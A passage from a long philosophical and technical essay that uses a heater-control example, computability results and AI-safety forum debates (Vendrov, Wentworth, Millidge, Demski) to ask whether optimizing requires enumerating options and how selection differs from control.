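The number of midpoints grows quickly with the number of settings. Suppose d heaters affect one another's results, and moving every knob by at most some amount changes the score by at most 44 times that amount. Each knob then needs 220 values, so the grid has 220^d combinations. Three heaters give about 10.6 million combinations, which a computer can handle. Ten give about 2.7 × 10²³, which would take more than 8 million years to check at a billion per second.

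In the worst case, no method that knows only the bound and the scores it has computed can do much better. Suppose every score so far is the same. A peak slightly more than 0.1 high could still fit between the points already tried, because a slope of 44 reaches that height over a very short distance. To rule out all such peaks, the search has to try a point in nearly every cell of the grid.

Many scores need fewer calculations than the worst case. With ten intervals instead of 220, every setting in an interval is within 0.05 of the midpoint, so its temperature differs from the midpoint's by at most 2.2 degrees. An interval whose midpoint misses 21 by more than 2.2 degrees therefore cannot contain the best setting. This eliminates eight of the ten, leaving 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.7 to 0.8. Dividing each of these into ten gives 20 more midpoints, including 0.705, which brings the room to 20.93 degrees.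 The search has reached the required accuracy after 30 calculations.

*A Constructive, Type-Theoretic Approach to Regression via Global Optimisation* (Ghica and Ambridge, 2020) traces this use of bounds to work by Moore and Young and by Piyavskii in the 1960s and 1970s. It calls such methods complete because they guarantee a result within a known margin of the best. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a short way downhill, is incomplete because it may settle in a valley that is not the deepest.

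*Convergent Global Optimisation via Constructive Real Numbers* (Ambridge, 2021) applied a complete search to 1.9x⁶ + 3x⁵ + x² with a tolerance of 0.01. Starting from the range −3 to 3, the search placed the lowest point between −1.237 and −1.200, and the lowest value between about −0.355 and −0.348. The function also has a shallower valley at x = 0, where its value is 0. Gradient descent with small steps ends there if it starts to the right of about −0.64.

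### The highest score and where it occurs

One result that Park and colleagues collect is that the maximum value of a computable function on [0,1] is a computable number, so a program can approximate it to any requested accuracy. The program doesn't need a value for L. It can run the function on rough readings of u and refine each reading until the function gives a sufficiently accurate result. Because [0,1] is compact, finitely many readings eventually cover it, and the highest result approximates the maximum.

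Finding where the maximum occurs is harder. Suppose the people in the room prefer two settings, a cheap one at 1/4 and a warm one at 3/4. Their score has a peak at each and falls in straight lines to 0 at u = 0, 1/2 and 1. The left peak has height 1 and the right one has height 1 + δ, where δ is a tiny computable number that may be positive, negative or zero. Approximating δ is enough to approximate the higher peak's height, but it may not be enough to determine which peak is higher.

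Suppose an algorithm always finds a highest point, and it receives a δ whose approximations are 0, 0, 0 and so on. After reading finitely many of them, it must output a location accurate enough to show which peak it has chosen. If it chooses the left peak, the approximations it has read are also compatible with a slightly positive δ, which would make the right peak higher and the answer wrong. If it chooses the right peak, a slightly negative δ causes the same problem.

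Giving the algorithm the program for δ doesn't help either. That program could run the algorithm on its own code, output 0 until the algorithm chooses a peak, and then make the other peak slightly higher.

In *From Computing Sets of Optima, Pareto Sets, and Sets of Nash Equilibria*, Kreinovich and Kubica credit the general theorem to Ernst Specker, who showed in 1959 that no algorithm can return a maximum point for every computable function on [0,1]. They add that even for polynomials with exactly two maximum points, no algorithm can return both points in every case.

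These results concern algorithms that must work for a whole class of functions. They don't show that any particular function has a maximum at a point that no program can compute. In the two-peak example, whatever δ is, there is a maximum at 1/4 or at 3/4, and both numbers are easy to compute. An algorithm can list both, and the list is certain to include a maximum. Le Roux and Pauly (2015), in *Finite Choice, Convex Choice and Finding Roots*, prove a similar result for the points where a function equals zero. If a continuous function on [0,1] is positive at 0, is not zero at 1 and has at most n local minima, their algorithm lists 3ⁿ numbers that include all its zeros. No algorithm can guarantee this with a shorter list.

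Some functions reach their maximum only at points that no program can compute. Park and colleagues mention a computable function from [0,1] to [0,1] that equals 0 somewhere but never at a computable number. Subtracting that function from 1 gives a score that reaches its maximum only at uncomputable numbers.

One way to build such a function is to cover the computable numbers with short intervals. The construction runs all programs in parallel and treats their outputs as approximations to numbers. When the kth program outputs an approximation with a stated error of at most 1/2^(k+4), the construction places an interval of width 1/2^(k+2) around it. Every computable number from 0 to 1 lies in one of these intervals, but their widths total at most 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/4, so they leave most of the range uncovered.

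We can build a function by adding tent-shaped peaks, one over each interval, with height 1/2 for the first interval found, 1/4 for the second and so on. The sum is positive at every computable number and 0 outside the intervals. It is computable because the first n peaks give its value to within 1/2ⁿ.

These intervals also show why it matters that the range includes uncomputable numbers. If the space contained only computable numbers, the intervals would cover it, but no finite number of them would, so it would not be compact. Escardó notes that exhaustive search of Cantor space likewise fails if tests only have to finish on computable sequences. A test could then look for the first interval containing the number its input describes. It would finish on every computable input, but there would be no limit on how many digits it might read.

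The heater avoids this problem because only one setting gives exactly 21 degrees. If a computable function on [0,1] reaches its maximum at only one point, a program can compute that point by repeatedly discarding intervals where the function stays clearly below the maximum. The remaining region shrinks towards the point.

### Near-optimal settings

A program can compute near-optimal settings even where it cannot compute exactly optimal ones. In the two-peak example, it can approximate δ to within ε, then choose the right-hand peak if the approximation is positive and the left-hand peak otherwise. It may choose the lower peak, but only if the peaks differ in height by no more than ε. For the function built from tents, a fine enough grid contains fractions that score as close to 1 as required, although no fraction scores exactly 1.

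Kreinovich and Kubica describe how to compute a whole set of near-optimal options. Their method uses two tolerances, because a single sharp limit would again require exact comparisons. A user might say that a difference of 1 percent doesn't matter but 2 percent does. The computed set contains every option within the smaller tolerance and none outside the larger one. It can be described by a finite list of points and a radius, and it consists of everything within that radius of a listed point.

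The heater's tolerances could be 0.1 and 0.2 degrees. A search can divide the knob's range into 1,000 intervals and keep those whose midpoints bring the room to within 0.15 degrees of 21. The temperature within an interval differs from the temperature at its midpoint by at most 0.022 degrees, so these intervals include every setting with an error of 0.1 degrees or less and none with an error above 0.2. The ten remaining intervals cover the settings from 0.702 to 0.712.

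For the heater, this kind of guarantee comes from smoothness (nearby settings give similar temperatures) and compactness (finitely many short intervals cover the knob's range). According to the enumeration argument, a complete list should provide the guarantee, but without smoothness even a complete list may save no work. If the 65,536 codes of a 16-bit knob had unrelated scores, finding the best would require trying all of them. Smoothness is also not enough without compactness. If the knob had no upper end, a higher peak could always lie beyond the settings already tried, just as a program still running could always stop at the next step.

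The grid method is therefore a counterexample to the third premise, that anything that finds a good option without enumerating every option must steer towards it. A process can fix the 220 midpoints in advance, score them in any order and output the best, which is within 0.1 degrees of the target. It does not steer, because no score affects which setting it tries next.

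## Whether optimizing requires trying candidates

The grid method still tries 220 settings, but the solver tries none and gets the exact answer. So optimizing doesn't always require trying options, let alone listing them all. But the first premise of the enumeration argument is that selectors, in particular, pick from options they can enumerate. Whether that is right depends on what a selector has to do with its options.

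AI safety researchers have mostly used the term "search" when debating whether optimizing requires trying candidates. Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally, but this definition is useful only if we know what counts as search. *Searching for Search* (2022), a post written at the AI company Conjecture, says that "we don't even know what 'search' is". Three definitions are worth comparing.

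- The listing definition: a process searches if it goes through all the options and evaluates each one.
- The candidate definition: a process searches if it evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best.
- The generality definition: a process searches if it can take in any objective from a broad class and return something that scores well on it.

### The exchange between Vendrov and Wentworth

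The candidate and generality definitions conflicted directly in the comments on a 2022 forum post, Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. The post argued that training rarely favours networks that search, because searching uses computation. One commenter asked whether a network had to be either pure search or no search. Vendrov agreed that search is a matter of degree, and said that a program "enumerating possible actions" and judging where each would lead is closer to search than one that turns its input directly into an action. Vendrov placed the thermostat at the opposite end from the model case, depth-first search, which follows one branch of a tree of options as far as it goes before backing up to try another.

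John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, asked Vendrov what he meant by "search" and rejected the answer. Wentworth defines a general search process as one that takes a problem or objective from a broad class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the objective. Enumerating and evaluating actions is one way to do this, but he considers it "wildly inefficient" and would call it brute force. He counts gradient descent as search because it works for a very broad class of objectives, even though it does almost none of its work by directly evaluating the consequences of actions. More advanced methods rely on such evaluation even less. People facing a hard problem spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and little on particular solutions.

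Vendrov agreed that gradient descent is a central example of search, but for the opposite reason, namely that it typically evaluates millions of candidates on realistic problems. Vendrov called a person who evaluates a few dozen possibilities "not very search-like". Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, is the extreme case, since it computes the answer without evaluating any possibilities. Vendrov found it strange to call that a search algorithm and thought Wentworth had described optimization in general. To avoid confusion, Vendrov switched to Demski's word "selection" and added the candidate definition to the top of the post, remarking that considering more candidates makes a process more search-like.

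Wentworth accepted that, in this usage, "search" and a narrow sense of "optimization" are nearly synonyms, and maintained that this narrow sense was the one that mattered for mesa-optimizers.

Vendrov used "enumerating" to mean producing options one after another. It cannot have meant making a complete list, since gradient descent, one of Vendrov's central examples, never comes close to trying every option. Demski may well have used the word in the same way, because *Selection vs Control* also assumes that a selector usually has no time to try everything.

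Later in the thread, Vendrov loosened the candidate definition during a discussion of AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. AlphaZero's tree search considers tens of thousands of positions before a move, but its neural network can also suggest a move by itself. One commenter was sure that the network alone was also searching. Vendrov was less sure, since the network might only be imitating the results of a search. Vendrov then said that a process need not literally go through solutions, as long as it behaves "as if it's iterating over solutions", especially on unfamiliar inputs.

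This revision brings back the cases that the candidate definition was meant to exclude. For any target from 10 to 32 degrees, the solver gives the same output as an extremely fine grid search would. Gauss-Jordan elimination likewise gives the answer that a perfect search through all possible values would find. If a system only has to behave as if it had tried the candidates, both count as searching.

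### How much work the candidates do

Measuring search by the number of candidates tried also makes a better algorithm count as less of a search. Binary search needs far fewer evaluations than the grid method, because a higher setting always makes the room warmer. It computes the temperature at the middle of the range of settings, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeats. It tries 0.5 (too cold), 0.75 (too warm), 0.625 (too cold) and so on, and its eighth setting gives 20.998 degrees. The solver needs no trials. Vendrov wrote that "an infinitely efficient search is just optimal control", since it never considers a poor action.

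That remark has nothing to do with continuity, though it sounds like support for the enumeration argument. The 16-bit knob has a finite list of 65,536 codes, and finding the best one takes 65,536 evaluations if every code is tried, about 16 with binary search, and still none with the formula.

Binary search also eliminates infinitely many settings with each temperature it computes, without examining them individually. Hudson's definition of search allows for this by letting "infinite continuums" of options be under consideration. Under that definition, a search starts with sets of options, repeatedly uses them to generate new sets, and ends by choosing one action. Hudson says the definition is so broad that it is useless for finding search inside a neural network.

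Gradient descent is harder to classify than the agreement between Vendrov and Wentworth suggests. Suppose that it works on the stored formula and tries to reduce the squared error, (T(u) − 21)². The slope of this error at u is

968u(2u² − 1),

and each step subtracts 0.0005 times the slope from u. Starting at 0.5, the algorithm moves to 0.621, 0.690, 0.706 and 0.7071, which gives 20.999 degrees. It never compares two settings. It doesn't even have to calculate the error at any of them, because the slope is enough. It outputs the last setting because it stopped there. Read literally, then, the candidate definition excludes plain gradient descent, although engineers often keep a record of the scores and save the best version, which would bring it back in.

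The same dispute came up again in *Optimisation* (2026), where Raymond Douglas distinguished behaviour guided by predictions from behaviour selected for its results. Douglas counts searching a game tree in Connect Four as prediction, whereas Demski counts it as selection. Douglas gave gradient descent on Atari games as an example of selection. A commenter objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection and no real competition. Another replied that it could be seen as selecting among all the possible small steps, with the slope determining which one is chosen.

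The reply is mathematically sound and directly relevant to continuous options. A network with many weights can take a small step in infinitely many directions. Let g be the gradient, which gives the slope for each weight. A small step s changes the score by about g · s, the sum of each slope times the change in its weight. Among all steps of the same length, the one directly opposite g gives the lowest sum. So a single calculation finds the best member of an uncountable set of steps. If this counts as selection, then selection doesn't require listing or trying the candidates. The commenter who objected also had a practical point, and cited a finding that language models trained with an evolutionary method turn out differently from those trained with gradient descent.

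A* search, a standard method for finding the shortest route on a map, evaluates candidates, but few of them are complete options. It keeps a collection of partial routes and adds the length of each to an estimate of the distance still to go. It always extends the route with the smallest total. A common estimate is the straight-line distance, which is never longer than the distance by road. A* can stop once a route that reaches the destination has the smallest total, because no unfinished route can turn out shorter.

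Two days after Vendrov's post, Wentworth (2022) continued the argument in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, pointing out that A* finds routes from Los Angeles to places on the way to Seattle, such as San Francisco or Sacramento, rather than generating and scoring whole routes. *Searching for Search* adds that a process may search through constraints, which aren't solutions or parts of solutions. Before considering any particular itinerary, someone planning a long trip can work out that they will need to book a flight and get to the airport. The number of candidates a process tries therefore depends on what we count as a candidate.

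### Answers without trials

Gauss-Jordan elimination shows how a process can pick one option out of a continuous space without visiting any other. Suppose that two heaters warm two adjoining rooms, both at 10 degrees to begin with. The heaters run at fractions p and q of their maximum power. The first room should reach 21 degrees and the second 17, which requires

20p + 4q = 11
4p + 20q = 7.

Subtracting a fifth of the first equation from the second removes p and leaves 19.2q = 4.8, so q = 0.25. Putting this into the first equation gives p = 0.5. The possible pairs of settings fill a square, and the method has produced only one of them.

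Calculus can do the same for convex functions, whose graphs curve upwards like a bowl. For the single heater, let p = u² be the fraction of maximum power. The squared error is (22p − 11)², which is convex. Its slope, 44(22p − 11), is zero only at p = 1/2. A convex function is lowest where its slope is zero, so no other value of p needs to be checked, and u is the square root of 1/2. A program that differentiates formulas symbolically can repeat this for any convex function if it can solve the resulting equation.

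The solver's own formula involves less algebra, but it ends with the same square root, and computers often find square roots by repeatedly improving an estimate. One method starts with u = 1 and keeps replacing u with the average of u and 0.5/u, which gives 0.75, then 0.7083, then 0.70711. These numbers are intermediate results in the calculation of one option. The solver never computes the temperature or the error for any of them, so it isn't trying them as candidates, in the sense of options that a process constructs and evaluates.

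All these methods need information about the objective in a form they can manipulate, such as an equation. A grid search needs only the objective's value at each point it tries. If we could get temperatures from T(u) but not see its formula, the simulator would still work, but the solver would have no equation to solve.

### Lookup tables and the meaning of "general"

If a process can search without trying anything, it is unclear what "search" excludes. Another commenter in the 2022 thread objected that Wentworth's description seemed to include lookup tables and every other way of solving a problem. Wentworth replied that his description excludes methods that work on only a few problems, and that AI researchers have historically used "search" to mean general problem solving.

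This answer rules out a table that stores the best heater setting for each whole-degree target from 10 to 32. It presumably rules out the solver too, because the infinitely many targets it accepts all pose the same problem with one number changed. Gauss-Jordan elimination is a borderline case, since it handles systems of linear equations of any size but nothing else. Vendrov said that Wentworth's description would include it, and Wentworth did not dispute this.

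But generality depends on a process's inputs and outputs, so a large enough table could be general too. A table that stored a passing code for every possible yes/no test on the 16-bit knob's 65,536 codes would be exactly as general as a program that tries the codes in turn. The table would need 2^65,536 entries, whereas the program takes a few lines. Requiring generality therefore rules out such tables only because nobody could build them.

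Wentworth's follow-up acknowledges this feature of the definition. It explains that evaluating consequences shows whether a search process is doing its job, but reveals little about how the process works inside. Anyone can check the resulting plan against the goal.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Someone can use a table or formula without trying any candidates, but its answers may still come from earlier trials. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) distinguishes between direct and amortized optimizers. A direct optimizer computes an answer for each new situation. The standard example is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible moves and their consequences each time it chooses a move. An amortized optimizer applies a function learned from earlier problems and their solutions. Amassing the solutions and learning the function takes a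 lot of work, but each new answer then takes little, so the initial work is spread over many uses.

The simulator is a direct optimizer, because it runs a new comparison for every target. To build an amortized version, we could run the simulator in advance for targets every 2 degrees from 20 to 30, store the best settings, and draw straight lines between them. The stored settings for 20 and 22 degrees are about 0.674 and 0.739. For a target of 21, the device outputs the value halfway between, 0.706, without comparing any candidates, and the room reaches 20.98 degrees.

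The device does worse outside the range it was built from. If someone asks for 12 degrees and the device extends its first line downwards, it outputs about 0.417, which warms the room to 13.8. The simulator would handle the same request correctly. More generally, Millidge expects an amortized optimizer to depend on how well its learned function extends to new cases, while a direct one can find the best answer if it has enough computing power.

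Neither half of the distinction matches the definition based on trying candidates. The solver computes its answer on the spot, as a direct optimizer does, but without trying any candidates. Millidge thinks that direct optimizers typically need a lot of iteration and search. One commenter doubted that anyone knows what direct optimizers need. Another found the distinction useful for answering whether optimization is the same as search, and concluded that search is only one way to optimize directly.

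Amortized optimizers have little trouble with continuous spaces because a learned function can output any number, as the device does when it outputs a setting that nobody stored. Continuous spaces are harder for direct optimizers. Millidge wrote in 2022 that Monte Carlo tree search "cannot really be applied" to continuous actions, and that no really good planning algorithms for them were known. A search tree needs a separate branch for each possible action, but a continuous action such as setting a steering angle has infinitely many possible values.

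At least one family of algorithms does rely on a list of options here, but the list can be partial. A planner can consider 10 steering angles at each moment, which makes 100,000 sequences of five decisions. Greater accuracy takes much more computation, as it does with a grid over several heaters. With 220 angles, there are about 515 billion sequences. Millidge suspects that continuous actions are harder only by a constant factor and that the right algorithms are still missing. A plain grid can't keep the difference to a constant factor, because refining it multiplies the work again at every step of the plan, so that would require a cleverer method.

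One such method combines the two kinds of optimizer. Millidge describes how game-playing systems such as AlphaGo use a learned function to suggest promising moves and then plan from there. Likewise, in the heater example, if the amortized device suggests a setting of 0.706 and gradient descent takes one step from there, the room reaches 20.999 degrees.

### What each definition requires

A poet may write line by line, keeping each line as it comes. Poems are finite texts, so a program could list them all, but the poet goes through no list and may never consider a second version of a line. Under Millidge's distinction, one possible explanation is that years of rejecting drafts have given the poet a habit of writing good lines. Whether a space can be listed is therefore independent of whether candidates are tried, since the poet tries none, while the simulator tries 101 settings from a range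 that no list exhausts.

| Process | Listing definition | Candidate definition | Generality definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | only if the grid contains every option | yes | yes |
| Random sampling | no | yes | yes, if good options are not too rare |
| Gradient descent | no | yes for Vendrov, no if taken literally | yes, for objectives with usable slopes |
| A* search | no | yes, if partial routes count | yes, among route-finding problems |
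| Symbolic differentiation of a convex function | no | no | yes, if it can solve the equation |
| The heater's square-root formula | no | no | no |
| Lookup table | no | no | no, at any feasible size |
| Poet writing line by line | no | only if the poet considers alternatives | yes, if the poet can write to any brief |

A hundred random settings have a 96 percent chance of including at least one within half a degree of the target, because such settings fill about 3 percent of the knob's range.

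Usage in machine learning doesn't settle which definition is right. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give best-of-N and chain-of-thought as examples of search methods. In best-of-N, a language model writes N answers and a program returns the one with the highest score, as the candidate definition requires. In chain-of-thought, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it may follow a single line of reasoning from start to finish, much as the poet does.

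Only the listing definition requires a list of all the options, and it would exclude random sampling, gradient descent and even simulated annealing, Demski's example of a selector. The candidate definition requires access on request, meaning the process can build and score any option it decides to try. The generality definition requires neither, as symbolic differentiation shows.

Demski's selectors construct options and get feedback on them, so the candidate definition fits them best. Under that definition, the first premise is true only if "enumerate" means producing some options one after another, as it did in Vendrov's comment. But in that sense the simulator enumerates settings from a continuous range every time it runs, so the second premise is false. If "enumerate" means listing every option, the second premise is true of the real numbers, but the first is false.

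## Whether a selector over continuous options is a controller

The grid method is a counterexample to the third premise of the enumeration argument because it finds a good setting without listing every option or steering towards that setting. But most people who optimize over continuous spaces use other methods. Gradient descent, binary search and simulated annealing all use earlier results to decide which point to try next, so in an everyday sense they steer. If this kind of steering makes a process a controller, then neural network training is control after all, and the grid method is only an unusual case.

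In discrete spaces too, selectors use earlier results to choose which option to evaluate next. Binary search works just as well on the 16-bit knob, where each temperature it computes determines which code it tries next. A good chess program looks further into the lines of play that seem promising so far. If using earlier results this way counted as control, chess programs would not be selectors, so it can't be a reason to treat continuous spaces differently.

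### Four combinations

If continuity turned selectors into controllers, the top right cell of this table would be empty.

| | Discrete options | Continuous options |
|---|---|---|
| Selector | choosing a chess move by tree search | gradient descent in a simulation |
| Controller | on-off thermostat | proportional thermostat |

The on-off thermostat is the switch from the heater example, which uses only the settings 0 and 1. A proportional thermostat turns the heater up further the colder the room is. Suppose it sets u to half the number of degrees the room is below 21, up to a maximum of 1. At 20 degrees it sets u to 0.5, and at 19 or below it runs the heater at full voltage. Between 19 and 21 degrees, it can use any setting between 0 and 1. The room settles at about 19.7 degrees, with u at 0.66. It stops short of 21 because at 21 this thermostat would turn the heater off. The two thermostats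 have very different option spaces, but both act on one real room, and every setting they use affects its temperature.

Engineers sometimes have to make a continuous controller discrete. *Deployment of an Online Feedback Optimization Controller for Reactive Power Flow Optimization* (Ortmann, Rubin and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller that went live in December 2022 on a Swiss electricity grid serving 100,000 people. Once a minute it reads voltages and power flows and adjusts 16 inverters, devices that feed power into the grid. Its mathematics uses continuous settings, but the hardware accepts only nine values of the quantity it adjusts, so the engineers restricted the controller to those nine. This made each update harder to compute but didn't turn the controller into a selector.

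The dispute is over the top right cell, because a supporter of the third premise would put gradient descent in the row below. We can test this with the heater, because the same rule can run either in a simulation or on the real room.

### The same rule in a simulation and in a room

The rule is

u ← u + 0.02 × (21 − T(u)).

This is the adjuster's rule with steps twice as large. Starting from 0.5, it gives 0.61, 0.666, 0.691 and 0.701, approaching 0.7071.

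First, suppose that the rule runs in a simulation. The program computes each temperature from the formula, and the heater stays off until the program sends it the last value. If the program had started from 0.1 or taken a thousand extra steps, nobody in the room would have noticed. This is selection, because the earlier settings are candidates that the program constructs and evaluates before it sets the heater.

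Now suppose the rule runs on the room itself. This is control, because the heater operates at each setting and a thermometer supplies each temperature. The occupants sit through 15.5 degrees, then 18.2, 19.8 and 20.5, and they would notice a worse starting point.

Both runs use the same rule and the same continuous range of settings, so neither the rule nor the range makes the second run control. If the knob instead has only 101 positions and the rule rounds to the nearest one, the settings are 0.61, 0.67, 0.69 and 0.70. The rule then stops, with the room at 20.8 degrees. This is still selection in the simulation and still control in the occupied room.

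The two runs produce the same numbers only because the formula is correct and the rule waits for the room to settle. If someone leaves a window open and the room is 2 degrees colder at every setting, the simulation still outputs 0.7071, which now heats the room to only 19 degrees. The run on the room keeps raising the setting until the thermometer reads 21, which happens at about 0.769. Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers*, describe this as the main attraction of running an optimization algorithm on a physical system. The controller needs only approximate information about how the output responds to a change in input, not a full model, and it cancels a constant disturbance without estimating it.

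When the rule runs on the room itself with a step of 0.06 instead of 0.02, it overshoots, and the room goes to 25.2 degrees, then 17.4, 23.9 and 18.5 before the swings die down. In a simulation, the same overshooting would only add some arithmetic.

If the rule doesn't wait for the system to settle, the two runs may end in different places. Hauswirth and colleagues give an example in which a gradient rule tries to minimize (y² − 1)², which is lowest when the output y is either −1 or 1. When they applied the rule to the formula alone, it settled at 1. They then connected the same rule, with the same starting point, to a simulated device that responds with a delay and some overshoot. Depending on how fast the rule changed the input, the output settled at 1, settled at −1 or diverged. The device was still responding to an early adjustment when the rule made the next one, so later choices depended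 on earlier ones. Demski lists this dependence as a mark of control, and it was absent when the rule ran on the formula.

Some controllers also evaluate alternatives, but they have to put each one into effect to do so. In extremum seeking, an old method that Hauswirth and colleagues review, the controller continually varies its input slightly and uses the effect on the output to work out which direction is better. A related method in *Two-point Random Gradient-free Methods for Model-free Feedback Optimization* (2025) estimates a direction from two evaluations, each of which requires the physical system to move to a new state.

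### The case for calling it control

The best argument for the third premise is that gradient methods and feedback laws are often the same equations. The heater rule is an example. Let

F(u) = (22/3)u³ − 11u.

The slope of F is 22u² − 11, which equals T(u) − 21. Subtracting 0.02 times the slope from u therefore adds 0.02 × (21 − T(u)), so the thermostat's rule is gradient descent on F. On the knob's range, F is lowest at 1/√2. Ortmann and colleagues call plain gradient descent on measured values "an integral controller", meaning one that keeps adding corrections until nothing is left to correct. *Towards robustness guarantees for feedback-based optimization* (2019) describes a similar method as a hybrid between an optimization algorithm and a feedback controller.

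*Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* takes the comparison further by treating a learning rule as a policy for moving across a loss landscape that the learner can see only in part. It finds the best policy by solving an optimal control problem. When the learner plans only a short way ahead, the solution is gradient descent. Planning further ahead gives momentum, a common variant that carries some of each step over into the next.

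This is a substantial point, and Demski had already conceded part of it by granting that a search algorithm acts as a controller of its own computation. But if the shared equations show that gradient descent is control, they also show that the thermostat is gradient descent. The equations also don't determine whether the intermediate weights matter to anyone. These weights usually don't matter in a data centre, but they do on a live website, to use Demski's example.

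Ivan Vendrov's remark that an infinitely efficient search is just optimal control points to a different kind of overlap. A simple problem from control theory shows what he may have had in mind. Suppose that a perfectly insulated room keeps whatever temperature it has, and that a unit which can both heat and cool changes the temperature by u degrees in each step. (Here u is a change in temperature, not a knob setting.) If the room is x degrees away from its target now, then in the next step it will be

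x′ = x + u

degrees away. Each step costs x² for discomfort plus u² for energy, and we want the lowest total over all future steps.

Doubling x would double every correction in the best plan and multiply every cost by four. So the lowest possible total must have the form Px², for some number P that we don't know yet. It must also equal the cost of this step plus the lowest cost from the next step onwards:

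Px² = the minimum over u of x² + u² + P(x + u)².

To find the minimum, we set the slope with respect to u to zero, as *Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control in Maximal Coordinates* (2020) does for systems with many variables. This gives 2u + 2P(x + u) = 0, so u = −Px/(1 + P). Putting that back into the equation gives P = 1 + P/(1 + P), which simplifies to P² = P + 1. The positive solution is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and the best correction is

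u = −0.618x.

A room that starts 10 degrees too warm gets corrections of −6.18, −2.36 and −0.90 degrees, which leave it about 0.56 degrees too warm. The total cost is 161.8, compared with 200 for removing the whole error at once and 166.7 for halving it at each step.

The minimum is taken over every real number u at each of infinitely many steps, without anyone listing or trying any of them. Once the control law is known, the controller doesn't need to search. It measures x and multiplies it by −0.618, so in that sense a perfectly efficient search has become control.

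But the derivation and the control are separate processes. The derivation happens once, before the unit is switched on, and produces only the law. The law then runs in the room for as long as the unit does. This division is easy to see when the number of steps is fixed, because the calculation works backwards from the last step, while the controller, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes, applies the result forwards in time. With one step left, the best correction is zero, since nothing afterwards counts. With two left it is −1/2 of x, with three −3/5, with four −8/13 and with five −21/34. These fractions are ratios of Fibonacci numbers and approach −0.618. McCausland, in *A Simple Optimal Control Sequence in Terms of Fibonacci Numbers*, expresses the best inputs for this system in the same numbers.

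### Selecting inside a control loop

Engineers often can't derive a control law in advance, because the system is too complicated or has limits that the formula doesn't account for. In model predictive control, the controller makes a new plan at every step. It measures the current state, uses a model to find the best sequence of inputs over a limited period, and applies only the first input.

Suppose the insulated room's controller plans three steps ahead. When the room is 10 degrees too warm, the best plan is −6, −2 and 0. The controller applies −6, which should leave the room 4 degrees too warm. It then drops the rest of the plan and makes a new one, which begins with −2.4 instead of −2 because the new plan reaches one step further ahead. If somebody opened a door in the meantime and the room is 5 degrees too warm, the new plan begins with −3.

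The possible plans are all the triples of real numbers, which form a three-dimensional space. The controller could search them with a grid, gradient descent or some other method, and the plans it rejects would never affect the room. The planning is therefore selection over a continuous space, carried out inside a controller. Contrary to the third premise, these descriptions are compatible, because "selector" applies to the planning and "controller" to the whole device.

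A controller can also behave the same way without planning as it runs. In explicit model predictive control, which Hauswirth and colleagues mention, engineers solve the planning problem in advance for the states that may come up, and the controller looks up the answer in a table. For the insulated room, the table reduces to one formula, u = −0.6x. Another version still plans, but runs only one iteration of the optimization algorithm at each step before acting, and continues from there at the next. It is hard to say how much of this second version is selection. Hauswirth and colleagues say that the boundary between computing an answer first and correcting by feedback isn't always clear.

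### Whether every trial counts

People have proposed several ways to distinguish selectors from controllers other than by continuity. Demski's favourite, with reservations, was the distinction between offline processes, where only the final output matters, and online processes, where every output matters. This fits the two runs of the heater rule well, but bandits and evolution are harder to classify this way.

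Demski called the multi-armed bandit a control problem because every pull of a slot machine wins or loses money. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, studied the same machines under two standards. Cumulative regret is the player's total loss, over all pulls, from not using the best machine. Simple regret measures only how far the machine the player recommends at the end falls short of the best one. The paper illustrates cumulative regret with medical trials, where each patient who gets the worse treatment is harmed, and simple regret with tests of a cosmetic cream, where the company cares about the formula it eventually sells.

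Suppose one machine pays out on 60 percent of pulls and another on 40 percent. A player who divides 1,000 pulls equally between them gives up about 100 wins but will almost certainly recommend the better machine. This strategy is poor under cumulative regret but excellent under simple regret.

Bubeck and colleagues proved that the two aims conflict, because the tighter a strategy's guarantee on cumulative regret, the larger its simple regret must be on some problems. Strategies that do well on cumulative regret soon pull the worse-looking machines only rarely, so they learn little more about them. Their simple regret falls at best as a power of the number of pulls, while pulling every machine equally often makes it fall exponentially. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a later survey, concludes that minimizing simple regret calls for different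 algorithms.

This supports Demski's test, but the exponential advantage appears only after many pulls. In simulations with 20 machines and a moderate number of pulls, a strategy built for cumulative regret also made better final recommendations than equal exploration, which spread the pulls too thinly. A selector may therefore benefit from using a controller's method, and it is still a selector if only the recommendation counts.

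Bubeck and colleagues also considered machines with a continuous range of levers, such as every number from 0 to 1. They asked when a strategy can make its recommendation approach the best possible payoff, and when it can make its average payoff per pull do so. If payoffs vary continuously from lever to lever, each is possible exactly when the set of levers contains a countable dense subset, as the numbers from 0 to 1 do. If payoffs may be arbitrary, each is possible exactly when the set of levers is countable. An uncountable range of levers can therefore make success impossible, but it does so for selectors and controllers alike.

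The proof includes a method for turning a selector into a controller. The player explores once and pulls the recommended lever once, explores again and pulls the new recommendation twice, explores again and pulls the next recommendation three times, and so on. After 100 rounds, the player has made 5,150 pulls, only 100 of them exploratory. The recommendations improve and the share of exploratory pulls shrinks toward zero, so the average payoff approaches the best possible.

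Evolution, which Demski regarded as obviously selection, is a harder case for the test. A commenter argued that it falls on the control side of almost all the features in Demski's post. Its feedback is noisy, each generation can differ only slightly from the last, it cannot backtrack, it cannot reach most of the space, and it never produces a final output. The commenter granted that evolution resembles selection in running on huge numbers of organisms in parallel and in accepting some and rejecting others at every step.

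Demski's test can't classify evolution in general, because the result depends on who cares about the outputs. A laboratory that breeds bacteria for a year to get one useful strain cares only about the last generation, so for the laboratory the process is selection. Wild animals have no final generation, and each animal's life matters to it, so for them the process is control. Genomes are strings over four letters, so at least this disagreement isn't caused by continuous options.

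### Search in a map and search in the territory

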